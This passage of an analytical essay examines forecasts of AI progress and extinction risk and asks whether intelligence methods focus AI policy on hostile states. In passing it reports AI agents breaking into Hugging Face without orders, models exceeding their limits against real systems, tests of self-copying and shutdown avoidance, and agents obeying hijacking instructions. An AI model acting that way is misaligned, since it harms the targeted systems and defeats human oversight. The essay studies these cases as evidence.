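The researchers also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried expert by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

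The figure is so low partly because the sceptics thought a positive finding very unlikely. Karger said they gave it about a 1 percent chance, and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent if it happened. That is a tenfold increase, but averaged over both outcomes it comes to:

0.01 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.009 percentage points

A question can therefore score badly as a crux and still be an excellent warning sign. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a step towards what the sceptics had said would change their minds. It does not settle the question by itself, because breaking into another company's systems does not demonstrate the ability to survive and spread without help.

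The two sides agreed more than a comparison of their headline forecasts would show. Both thought there was roughly a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of extinction or some other very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the worried experts put it at 40 percent. But the worried experts expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

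The sceptics and the worried experts reached those dates from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried experts started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. IARPA's training taught forecasters to look for reference classes like these, but it does not show which one AI belongs in.

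The study recruited people from the two ends of the debate, so it cannot show how opinion divides among AI specialists as a whole. The two sides may also disagree less in practice than their probability estimates suggest. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of losing most of humanity.

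### How the short-term forecasts turned out

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Four of these questions were about AI test results: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages of text), and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

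| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The averages are correct because the superforecasters' four figures add up to 38.9 and the experts' to 98.5. Both groups gave each result less than a 50% chance, and the superforecasters were much less accurate.

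The Olympiad question is easy to score by hand. The event happened, so the Brier scores for the two groups' probabilities are:

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

Experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

An uninformed forecast of 50 percent would have received a Brier score of 0.25. The two groups' Brier scores were almost equally bad, although the experts had thought the medal nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters had. Their logarithmic scores differ more clearly, at 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts.

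Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two crude formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, as it had in IARPA's tournament. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

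Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about clean energy. Their greater accuracy on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency among experts to expect fast progress in their own field.

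### Why they underestimated AI

The superforecasters' habit of starting from base rates may explain their low forecasts. If AI systems have never come close to an Olympiad gold medal, a forecaster who looks at the past will give a low probability to one within three years. The follow-up study also recorded the sceptics' belief in slow change, which is consistent with this explanation.

But the clean-energy results are evidence against a simple version of this explanation. People who always expected the near future to resemble the past would not have predicted such a sharp fall in the price of hydrogen. Forecasters also have to choose which feature of the past to project. Those who looked at the level of AI performance in 2022 would have expected a long wait, but a much shorter one if they looked at how fast scores had been rising. Either could serve as a base rate, so the forecasters' mistake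 may have been in which one they chose.

Experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6 percent, two and a half times the superforecasters' average. That gap would fit the idea that the superforecasters may have known too little about AI, but the experts also thought the actual result less likely than not on all four questions. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* reports that earlier forecasts for MATH and MMLU were also too low, with actual performance after the first year far out in the upper tail of the forecasters' predictions. The specialist who wrote the post, and who had commissioned some of the forecasts, admits to having underestimated progress too, along with other experts.

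Technical knowledge therefore explains part of the difference between the groups, but not the mistake they shared. A better test would be to thoroughly brief a randomly chosen half of a group of superforecasters on how AI systems are trained and why the systems' scores have been rising, then see whether their forecasts improved.

The forecasters may also have been mostly unlucky. The four AI questions were not independent tests, because one cause, such as the success of larger language models, could have raised the scores on all of them. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four results, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. That would favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1.

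If a single cause drove all four results, so that anything strong enough to win the Olympiad medal would also produce the other three, the chance of all four equals the chance of the medal, and the evidence favours the experts by only 3.7 to 1. The true ratio is probably between these extremes. Even at the low end, a 2.3 percent forecast for something that then happened is a bad miss, and luck becomes a less convincing explanation as similar misses accumulate in later years.

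### The expert panel

The institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which is planned to run for three years. In the 2025 results, most forecasts fell far short of the claims of AI company heads that superintelligence was imminent (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so reporting only the panel's median leaves out a lot of both.

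The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had made a claim in September about one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations. If mathematicians accept the claim, the forecasting question could be settled about 14 years before the deadline. That would suggest that many experts had the timing wrong, though it would not make 60 percent a bad forecast.

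Asking the same people similar questions over time can show whether they learn. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about METR's measure of how long a task AI can handle, where length is the time the task would take a skilled person. In that survey, the basis for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour tasks 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR's chart already showed a model at 3 hours 6 minutes.

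After the May measurement, the task length needed to rise by only another 10 percent in almost eight months to reach the forecast of 3.4 hours, a rate of doubling about once in five years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) had estimated that the length of tasks that models complete half the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The forecast therefore looks much too low, although some experts must have answered before the May measurement came out, and METR's estimates for the best models are uncertain. The question has not yet closed.

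The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also acknowledges that recent test results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. If so, the underestimation seen in 2022 has persisted among people who follow AI for a living, which is further evidence against blaming it on the superforecasters' lack of technical knowledge.

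Superforecasters may no longer expect advanced AI later than experts do. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert thought there was an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the experts' median date for it was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. In the 2022 tournament, the experts had expected an advanced AI system by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. The definitions and the people differ, so this is only weak evidence that the two groups have moved closer on timing.

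Both groups also thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050, in a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute asked for many of the forecasts again, assuming particular speeds of AI progress, to estimate how much of the risk comes from speed. This design is useful to officials, who can influence the speed of progress more easily than they can settle an argument about extinction.

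One early mistake shows why such surveys need careful reading. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked panellists, in effect, what share of the panel would eventually choose each description. It first reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios, then corrected the report after readers objected, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. An expected share of 25 percent for rapid progress could mean a one-in-four chance that everyone on the panel will choose it, or near-certainty that a quarter of them will. Only the first is close to a 25 percent chance of rapid progress.

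### Whether short-term accuracy says anything about extinction

The institute compared forecasters' accuracy on the 38 scored short-term questions with their estimates of each long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero. If the more accurate forecasters had consistently given higher or lower estimates of extinction risk, that would have been a reason to lean towards their view. The test was weak because few of the questions were about AI, and the outcomes on those may have shared a cause, so it could easily have missed a real but modest relationship.

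The argument for taking short-term accuracy seriously is that estimates of extinction risk from AI depend partly on how soon AI will become very capable, and the scored questions bear on that. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 percent, or 1 percent assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070. Forecasters who had underestimated the speed of progress should therefore probably have raised their estimates of extinction risk.

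This correction would not bring the superforecasters into agreement with the AI experts in the same survey. If the superforecasters were certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their estimate would be 1 percent, half the 2 percent that the experts gave without that assumption. With it, the experts' estimate rose to 6 percent, six times the superforecasters'. The remaining disagreement would be about whether AI systems would turn against people and whether people could stop them, and a mathematics test provides very little evidence about either.

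The answers also seem inconsistent with one another. The superforecasters' date of 2060 for an advanced AI system implies at least a 50 percent chance that it would exist by 2070. If that system counts as AGI and brings a 1 percent risk of extinction, their overall estimate should be at least 0.5 percent, but they gave 0.225 percent. The experts' date of 2046 and 6 percent risk likewise imply an overall estimate of at least 3 percent, but they gave 2 percent. The survey defined AGI differently from the tournament's advanced AI system, and medians need not add up, so the mismatch may not show that any one person was inconsistent. It is still a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

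People who doubt that forecasting skill transfers can also point out that estimates of small probabilities change easily with a question's wording. The institute asked several hundred members of the public about extinction from AI by 2100, and the median answer was 2 percent. It then showed them the odds of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. When it removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the new lowest number.

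The public may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely, and chosen a figure that seemed to express that. Superforecasters and experts have more practice with probabilities, so the effect on them is probably smaller, but the institute had not tested them when Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris. He said most forecasting research concerns events with a probability between 20 and 80 percent. He hopes to learn more from questions about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings, because researchers can check those answers.

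Reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict others' forecasts, could support the superforecasters' view. In both groups, people who scored better gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The best fifth of the superforecasters gave 0.088 percent for 2100. The best fifth of the AI experts gave 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for AI experts as a whole, but that fifth was only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts together. They predicted the experts' views no better than the experts did.

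Self-selection may also have biased both groups. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not join because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, and he suspected that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the dangers to take part. The true probability may not lie between the two medians.

The record since 2022 is a good reason to expect AI to advance faster than either group's median forecast. It supports moderately raising the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk, because it suggests that advanced AI will arrive sooner. It does not provide a sound basis for choosing between the two groups' extinction estimates of 0.38 and 3 percent.

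### From Foretell to RAND

Officials usually need forecasts for dates earlier than 2100. In 2020 CSET, the Georgetown centre that Matheny founded, opened a public forecasting site called Foretell to put questions about technology and security to a crowd. Foretell became INFER, which now belongs to RAND's Forecasting Initiative. CSET broke broad policy problems into smaller questions whose answers would be known soon enough to score the forecasts, which avoids most of the difficulties with extinction estimates. However, a crowd can be accurate on every small question and still miss a danger that nobody asked about.

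Showing that such forecasts change decisions is much harder. Karger thinks weather forecasts have clearly saved lives, but he told Rodriguez and Harris that there is less evidence so far that crowd or expert forecasts of world events are useful. He thinks one reason is that an official can defend a decision based on an analyst's explanation more easily than one based on a number from strangers on the internet. To show an effect, RAND would have to record what an official planned before seeing a forecast and what the official did afterwards.

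Matt Clancy, who studies whether scientific research does more good than harm, did his calculations with each group's tournament forecasts and found that the results depended heavily on which he used. Karger considers this kind of comparison the best use of the forecasts. If a policy makes sense at both 0.38 and 3 percent, officials can adopt it without deciding which group to believe. If it makes sense at only one of those figures, they know which disagreement their decision depends on.

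## Whether the methods narrow attention to hostile states

Forecasts and risk models cover only the dangers that someone has chosen to examine. Critics of security thinking in AI policy suspect that people with an intelligence background look mainly for hostile states, and so give too little attention to accidents, loss of control and social harms.

### The theory behind the charge

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described securitization, the process by which an issue becomes a security issue. Someone with authority claims that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, such as their state, and that ordinary politics is too slow to deal with it. If the audience accepts the claim, the speaker can take measures that people would otherwise resist, such as secrecy or the suspension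 of normal rules.

An official makes a claim of this kind by arguing that China will dominate the world if it builds advanced AI first, and that Congress should therefore exempt American developers from regulation. People who warn of human extinction and want governments to halt AI development make the same kind of claim about humanity as a whole, so treating AI as a security issue doesn't have to mean concentrating on hostile states.

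The theory also does not establish whether a threat is real, since governments can securitize both real and imaginary dangers. A critic who thinks officials focus too much on rival states still has to show that other harms are larger or more neglected.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that merely describing AI as a race between countries could lead developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker objected that policymakers' focus on hypothetical weapons built with AI had crowded out discussion of how armed forces already use AI for surveillance and choosing targets. In their view, a focus on hostile actors can hide harms caused by one's own government.

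### Four possible causes

Even if intelligence-trained people concentrate on hostile states, their methods may not be the reason. The table lists four possible causes and the evidence to expect if each were the main one.

| Possible cause | What an observer would expect |
|---|---|
| Models that need an enemy | Analysts who use adversary models neglect accidents, but analysts who use other intelligence methods do not |
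| Questions chosen because they can be resolved | Work concentrates on events with a clear date and public evidence |
| Customers who ask about rivals | The focus changes when the government or the remit changes, even if the methods stay the same |
| Recruits' prior interests | People keep the same focus when they change employers, whatever the new employer asks for |

Adversary models can contribute to a focus on hostile states because they start from an actor's intent, and accidents have none. The need for resolvable questions is a weaker explanation. It could explain why a forecasting site has few questions about extinction or about a gradual loss of trust in what people read. But the theft of an AI model by a Chinese agency might stay secret for decades, whereas governments publish unemployment figures every month. If forecasters chose questions only for their clear answers, they would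 probably ask more about jobs than about espionage.

### The 2026 threat assessment

US agencies publish an unclassified Annual Threat Assessment because Congress requires a yearly report on threats to national security. The AI section of the March 2026 edition (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) has 15 sentences, six of which are about competition between countries. The agencies write that leading in AI gives the United States a "first-mover advantage", and that China is the most capable competitor and aims to take the lead by 2030.

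Two sentences in the section are about control. One calls it "essential" for people to keep control of AI systems and their uses. The other calls for careful engineering to reduce the risk of AI autonomy before AI is deployed widely in defence and intelligence. The section does not mention unfair decisions, lost jobs or accidents in civilian systems.

The statements about control are also vaguer than the rest of the assessment. Elsewhere the agencies use standard probability words, judging for example that foreign hackers and ransomware groups "almost certainly" will continue their attacks. They give advice about control but name no warning signs and don't estimate how likely a loss of control is, so a reader can't tell whether they consider it a remote possibility or an even chance.

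This supports the charge, but the document is meant to cover only the most direct and serious threats to the United States, mainly over the next year, so social harms at home would be an odd subject for it. The agencies also offer policymakers more information in classified settings.

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that the assessment omits disinformation. This omission is hard to attribute to models that require an adversary. Such models suit foreign propaganda campaigns very well, so if they had determined the assessment's subjects, disinformation would probably have been included.

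### New names and remits for the AI institutes

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It wanted the institute to focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objected to the explicit exclusion of bias.

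The United States followed in June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new tasks included assessing adversaries' AI systems, checking them for foreign influence or hidden access, and tracking international competition.

These changes narrowed the two institutes' work in different ways. Britain dropped a social harm from its institute's remit and kept a list of crimes that many kinds of group might commit and weapons they might seek. The United States added foreign rivals to its institute's remit. Only the American change clearly fits the criticism that attention has moved towards hostile states.

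CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow instructions meant to hijack them. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, the model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

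The results matter to anyone who uses the models, because an agent that obeys a stranger's hidden instructions is unsafe wherever its developer is based. The tests can also be used on models from countries that aren't hostile. In late 2024, the American institute, still under its old name, and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The renamed centre could have kept publishing mainly on American models with much the same methods, so its attention to China probably came from its remit. It still examined American products, and in 2025 it worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security weaknesses in theirs.

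### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new White House group called the Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. In a September interview with CNBC, Clayton had called AI a "national security issue" and rejected a pause in development because other countries would continue, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), an NPR report.

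He then told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". AFP reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief* (Khaleej Times, 2026) that he thought falling behind would increase known and unknown risks, particularly from adversaries, and that leading would make those risks easier to address.

Clayton's remarks only partly match the theory of securitization. He presents rivals as a grave threat, but he uses that threat to defend continued development, which companies are already pursuing, and he does not ask for emergency powers. His argument is also incomplete, because being first might help the United States defend itself against Chinese AI but would not by itself make American AI systems easier to control.

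The group's formal task is broader than his remarks. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and it will review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The review could cover agents that act without instructions. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, is a member. The group will also reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to the AP summary in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

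Clayton's career is evidence that his views did not come from tradecraft. He is a Wall Street lawyer and former financial regulator, and the Senate confirmed him as intelligence chief only in July. Trump had already been arguing that a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage.

Clayton's two jobs create a different problem, because he now oversees the intelligence agencies while also leading a policy of staying ahead of China. Tulsi Gabbard, who was intelligence director in March, told senators that her briefing conveyed the agencies' assessment of the threats (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). ICD 203 requires analysis to be independent of political considerations, but an analyst who concluded that racing China makes loss of control more likely would be contradicting the director's own policy.

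### What 111 security practitioners think

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), whose warning scale for loss of control appeared earlier, surveyed 111 people who work on national security. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. It describes the questions but does not give the exact wording of each, so the left-hand column of the table follows its descriptions.

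| Question, as IST describes it | Answers |
|---|---|
| Top three threats from AI to US national security | Adversarial misuse 72%; automated disinformation 51%; cybersecurity weaknesses in AI systems 39%; people gradually ceding agency to AI 39% |
| Probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; middle half of answers from 15% to 75% |
| Probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents said at least 10% |
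| Effect of AI on the risk of escalation between the US and China | Increases it 54%; reduces it 7%; uncertain 27% |
| Whether the US should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons | Supported 61%; opposed 10%; uncertain 17% |
| Balance between the speed of AI development and safety | Balanced 38%; towards safety 32%; towards speed 29% |
| Most effective regulatory approach to AI cyber risks (42 respondents) | Some form of standard 93% |

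"Adversarial misuse" includes attacks by terrorists and criminals as well as states, so the first row supports the charge less than it seems to. The question was also about threats to national security, which invites people to think of enemies. When IST asked directly about control, 87 percent of respondents put the chance of AI operating outside it at 10 percent or more.

The military questions produced a similar pattern. Respondents' greatest concern about military AI was that it would speed up decisions beyond human command, which 62 percent placed in their top three. Adversary AI that erodes American technological superiority came third in the average ranking, behind autonomous weapons that kill without human authorisation. The 42 people who answered the nuclear questions most feared accidental use of nuclear weapons, according to their written comments.

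The 33 percent median is hard to interpret because AI "outside human control" can be read loosely or strictly. Only about a quarter of respondents gave a 10 percent or higher chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10 million people, so many were probably counting much smaller failures. Under a loose reading, these might include a single agent that escapes for a few hours.

The 93 percent figure for regulation is also narrow, because respondents were choosing among ways to deal with AI cyber risks. Those who chose regulation disagreed about its form. Thirty-six percent of respondents preferred federal rules combined with rules for each industry, 31 percent preferred industry rules alone, and 26 percent wanted mandatory federal requirements across all industries. Most respondents were cybersecurity experts.

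IST's foreword overstates another result in claiming that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. Only 56 people gave usable answers about both the risk and their acceptable limit. About 34 of them, or 31 percent of the whole sample, put the risk in the same range as their limit or in a higher range. Twenty-four percent of those asked about an acceptable limit were too uncertain to name one.

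The sample may lean towards concern about loss of control. IST ran the project with support from the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely. IST sent 350 invitations through professional networks, added people participants suggested, and offered $150 for completing the survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in AI risk are probably overrepresented. They also listed the options in the same order for everyone, which can favour options near the top.

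The survey also did not mainly sample people trained in intelligence analysis. Eighty-seven percent of respondents had served in the US government, but only about a fifth of those, roughly 20 people, had worked in an intelligence agency. Sixteen percent of all respondents listed intelligence as an area of expertise, while 55 percent listed technology or technology policy. The results are therefore better evidence about the wider security community than about the effects of tradecraft.

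Respondents answered the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and the other incidents that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss became public after that. Although they describe the survey as coinciding with the most serious AI incidents on record, respondents were already concerned about control before any of these disclosures.

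### Intelligence methods without an enemy

IST's warning scale has serious flaws, but it is evidence against the charge that intelligence methods narrow attention to hostile states, because it applies one of these methods to AI systems that escape control. The forecasting methods that IARPA funded have also been applied well beyond hostile states, since Tetlock's team used them to ask about human extinction from AI.

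Some former intelligence officials have worked on these dangers too. Matheny included misalignment among the ways AI might cause extinction, and RAND has studied how governments should prepare for loss of control. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general who held senior posts in defence intelligence, wrote the foreword to IST's survey with IST's chief executive. They urge AI companies to help build independent testing capacity instead of putting their resources into the capability race, whereas Clayton argues for staying ahead.

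After ministers put "security" in its name, the British institute continued to study AI that acts on its own. In 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests for whether AI agents could copy themselves to other computers and keep running. In August 2026 it reported an incident of its own, one of several that summer in which models exceeded their limits and acted against real systems. An institute concerned only with human enemies would have had little reason to build such tests, though it would still have had to deal with the incident.

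These cases show that people can use intelligence methods on dangers that have no human enemy, but a handful of examples can't show how often they do. This work also barely covers social harms, so the evidence against the charge is much stronger for loss of control than for lost jobs or unfair decisions.

### Whether political demand explains the focus

If politics sets the focus, the subjects should change with the government even when the agencies keep their methods. The threat assessments fit this prediction. The 2024 edition, under President Biden, included sections on environmental change and health security. The 2026 edition, under Trump, lists neither in its contents and mentions extreme weather as an indirect cause of migration. Both editions came after ODNI reapproved ICD 203 in June 2023. A comparison of the two in Small Wars Journal (2026) reports a clear shift in how the agencies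 describe the world's threats.

The institutes' new remits also suggest that political decisions, rather than the methods, direct attention to hostile states, because ministers announced the remits and the tests did not have to change. China is a similar case. Jinghan Zeng argued in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that the central government there had presented AI as a security matter to mobilise local officials, companies and the public. It did not need American analytic standards to do so.

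Political demand doesn't fully explain which states the assessments feature. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea appear in both the 2024 and the 2026 assessments, despite a change of president. Their continued presence could reflect the agencies' methods or staff, the law that requires the report, or the four countries' actual behaviour.

Tradecraft also helps political demand shape what analysts write about. ICD 203 directs analysts to address the issues that matter to their customers, so an agency that follows the directive well will write more about China when the president asks more about China. It would also write more about loss of control if a president asked about that. Whether the method narrows attention to hostile states therefore depends on what the customer asks about.

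Analysts may also help create, over several years, the demand for analysis that they later meet. Presidents and members of Congress worry about China partly because of what intelligence agencies have told them. Anthropic's attribution of a hacking campaign to the Chinese state also soon became an argument in Congress against selling China advanced chips.

The interests of recruits are harder to separate from the other factors. A person who has spent 20 years studying Chinese hackers may continue to do so at an AI company out of personal interest, or because the company hired them to do it. The IST survey gives some reason to doubt that a security career makes people ignore everything else. Concern about national security also isn't limited to these recruits. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an MIT survey in which 272 AI experts from around the world named national security among the three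 sectors most vulnerable to AI risk.

Overall, the evidence favours political demand as the main reason for the changes since 2025. Adversary models probably add to the effect where analysts rely on them heavily.

### Whether hostile states deserve the attention

A defender of the agencies could argue that they are right to concentrate on hostile states. In its 2026 assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community calls China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American government, business and infrastructure networks. It also estimates that North Korean hackers bring in at least $1 billion a year from cryptocurrency theft and other financial crime to pay for weapons programmes. Few estimates of accidents or social harm from AI rest on comparable evidence of current harm.

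A commentary in The National Interest (2026) praises the assessment for concentrating on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but criticizes the agencies for hedging too much about specific cyber operations that are already under way. On this view, the public assessment gives too little attention to what hostile states are doing.

The division of labour is also a good argument for intelligence agencies focusing on hostile states. They can intercept foreign communications and recruit spies, which a consumer protection agency cannot do, but they have no comparable advantage in measuring bias in credit decisions. Their focus is a problem only if nobody else in government covers the other harms, or if officials treat the agencies' list as a complete account of AI risk.

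Work on hostile states can reduce other dangers too. A company that protects its model weights against Chinese spies also makes it harder for anyone to run the model without safeguards, and better network monitoring might catch both human intruders and AI agents.

The strongest objection is that some officials use the threat from rivals to justify accepting more risk elsewhere. The US Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026, as quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In that sentence, the department weighs one danger against the other without giving a probability for either.

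Suppose, with invented figures, that moving faster cuts the chance of a rival gaining a decisive lead from 20 to 15 percent but raises the chance of a serious loss of control from 3 to 6 percent. If the two outcomes would be equally bad, moving faster is better, because the 5-point reduction is larger than the 3-point increase. If loss of control would be twice as bad, the increase counts as 6 points and moving faster is worse. Officials might have good grounds for their choice, but no one can judge it without the likelihoods and assumptions, which an analyst following ICD 203 would have to state.

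### Klippenstein's defence of the agencies

On this subject, the journalist Ken Klippenstein distrusts nearly everyone in the debate except the intelligence agencies. *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (Klippenstein, September 2026) argues that AI companies gain publicity and status from warnings of catastrophe. He adds that calling AI a national security issue puts it in the same class as nuclear weapons and out of the public's reach, which is close to the securitization charge. He also points out that two prominent sceptics, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, favour openly released models and would benefit from lighter regulation.

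Klippenstein thinks the most reasonable account is the agencies' view that AI magnifies existing threats. He quotes three passages from the 2026 assessment, two on human control and one on the expected effect of AI and quantum computing on national security, and calls them the "sum total" of what the agencies say about AI's dangers. They do not mention extinction or a machine uprising.

He also cites the Department of Homeland Security's list of five AI problems: disinformation, cybercrime, radicalisation, knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, and tampering with AI safety controls. He notes that nearly all of these existed before AI. He then cites a RAND assessment of catastrophic risks, according to which AI could add chaos to existing problems without being superintelligent.

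His case has strengths. Company warnings come from people with money at stake, and officials can prepare for worse fraud and cyberattacks without deciding whether superintelligence is possible. The agencies also have little to gain from the publicity he describes, though he concedes they sometimes inflate threats.

But he reads too much into the agencies' silence. An assessment that mainly covers the next year would omit a danger expected in 2035 even if its writers were worried about it. OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* observes that critics complain every year that the public edition is too vague or too cautious. The edition's mild language is therefore weak evidence of what analysts believe.

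The three quotations in Klippenstein's summary also leave out the passages on competition. He criticises Trump for treating AI as part of a new Cold War with China, but the agencies share part of that view. They write in the same section that other powers' progress is challenging American security advantages.

The Homeland Security list, from autumn 2024, has a more serious gap because all five items involve people who misuse AI or tamper with it. By the time Klippenstein wrote, OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems without orders. That was far from an apocalypse, but it does not fit the description of AI as merely magnifying what hostile people were already doing.

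Intelligence agencies also have no special access to the evidence that would settle the question. They may know more about Chinese laboratories than anyone else outside China, but engineers who can run experiments are better placed to judge whether a new training method makes a model deceptive. The agencies' modesty may simply reflect the limits of their expertise.

### How to separate method from politics

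Researchers could begin by sorting everything the British and American institutes published before and after the 2025 changes by whether it concerns hostile states, other misuse, accidents and loss of control, or social harms. The two institutes use similar tests but answer to different governments. If American publications moved towards China and British ones did not, the cause would more likely be the customer than the methods.

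AI agents also became much more capable over the same period, which alone could have changed the research topics. Researchers would need a comparison group, such as university laboratories that received no new remit. They would also have to allow for secrecy, since an institute may publish its work on Chinese models but keep its work on American models private.

An experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could recruit people with no intelligence background and teach a random half of them adversary models, structured techniques and the ICD 203 standards. The others would take an unrelated course of the same length. Half of each group would then list the most serious harms AI could cause in their country over the next three years, while the other half listed AI threats to national security. People who did not know which group had written each list would sort the answers.

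The figures in this table are invented. They give the average share of listed harms that involve a hostile state.

| Training | Neutral question | National security question |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated course | 20% | 50% |
| Intelligence methods | 25% | 55% |

In this example, the training adds 5 percentage points and the wording of the question adds 30. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect of the wording would require about 22 people, and the same chance of detecting the effect of the training would require about 780. With 111 people, as in the IST survey, the researchers could reliably detect a training effect only if it were about 13 points or more.

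Giving some groups only adversary models and others only forecasting or warning methods would show which technique affects their attention to hostile states. The effect of a long intelligence career is harder to study, because researchers cannot assign people to one at random. Comparing serving analysts with engineers on the neutral question would show whether their interests differ, but not whether the job had changed the analysts or attracted people who already thought that way.

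Volunteers in an experiment also don't have a director whose policy they might contradict. An agency could test for that pressure by asking a second team to list the main dangers from AI without seeing the customer's request. If the second team's list included loss of control and the official assessment barely mentioned it, the agency would know that the request or a later edit caused the omission, since both teams used the same methods.
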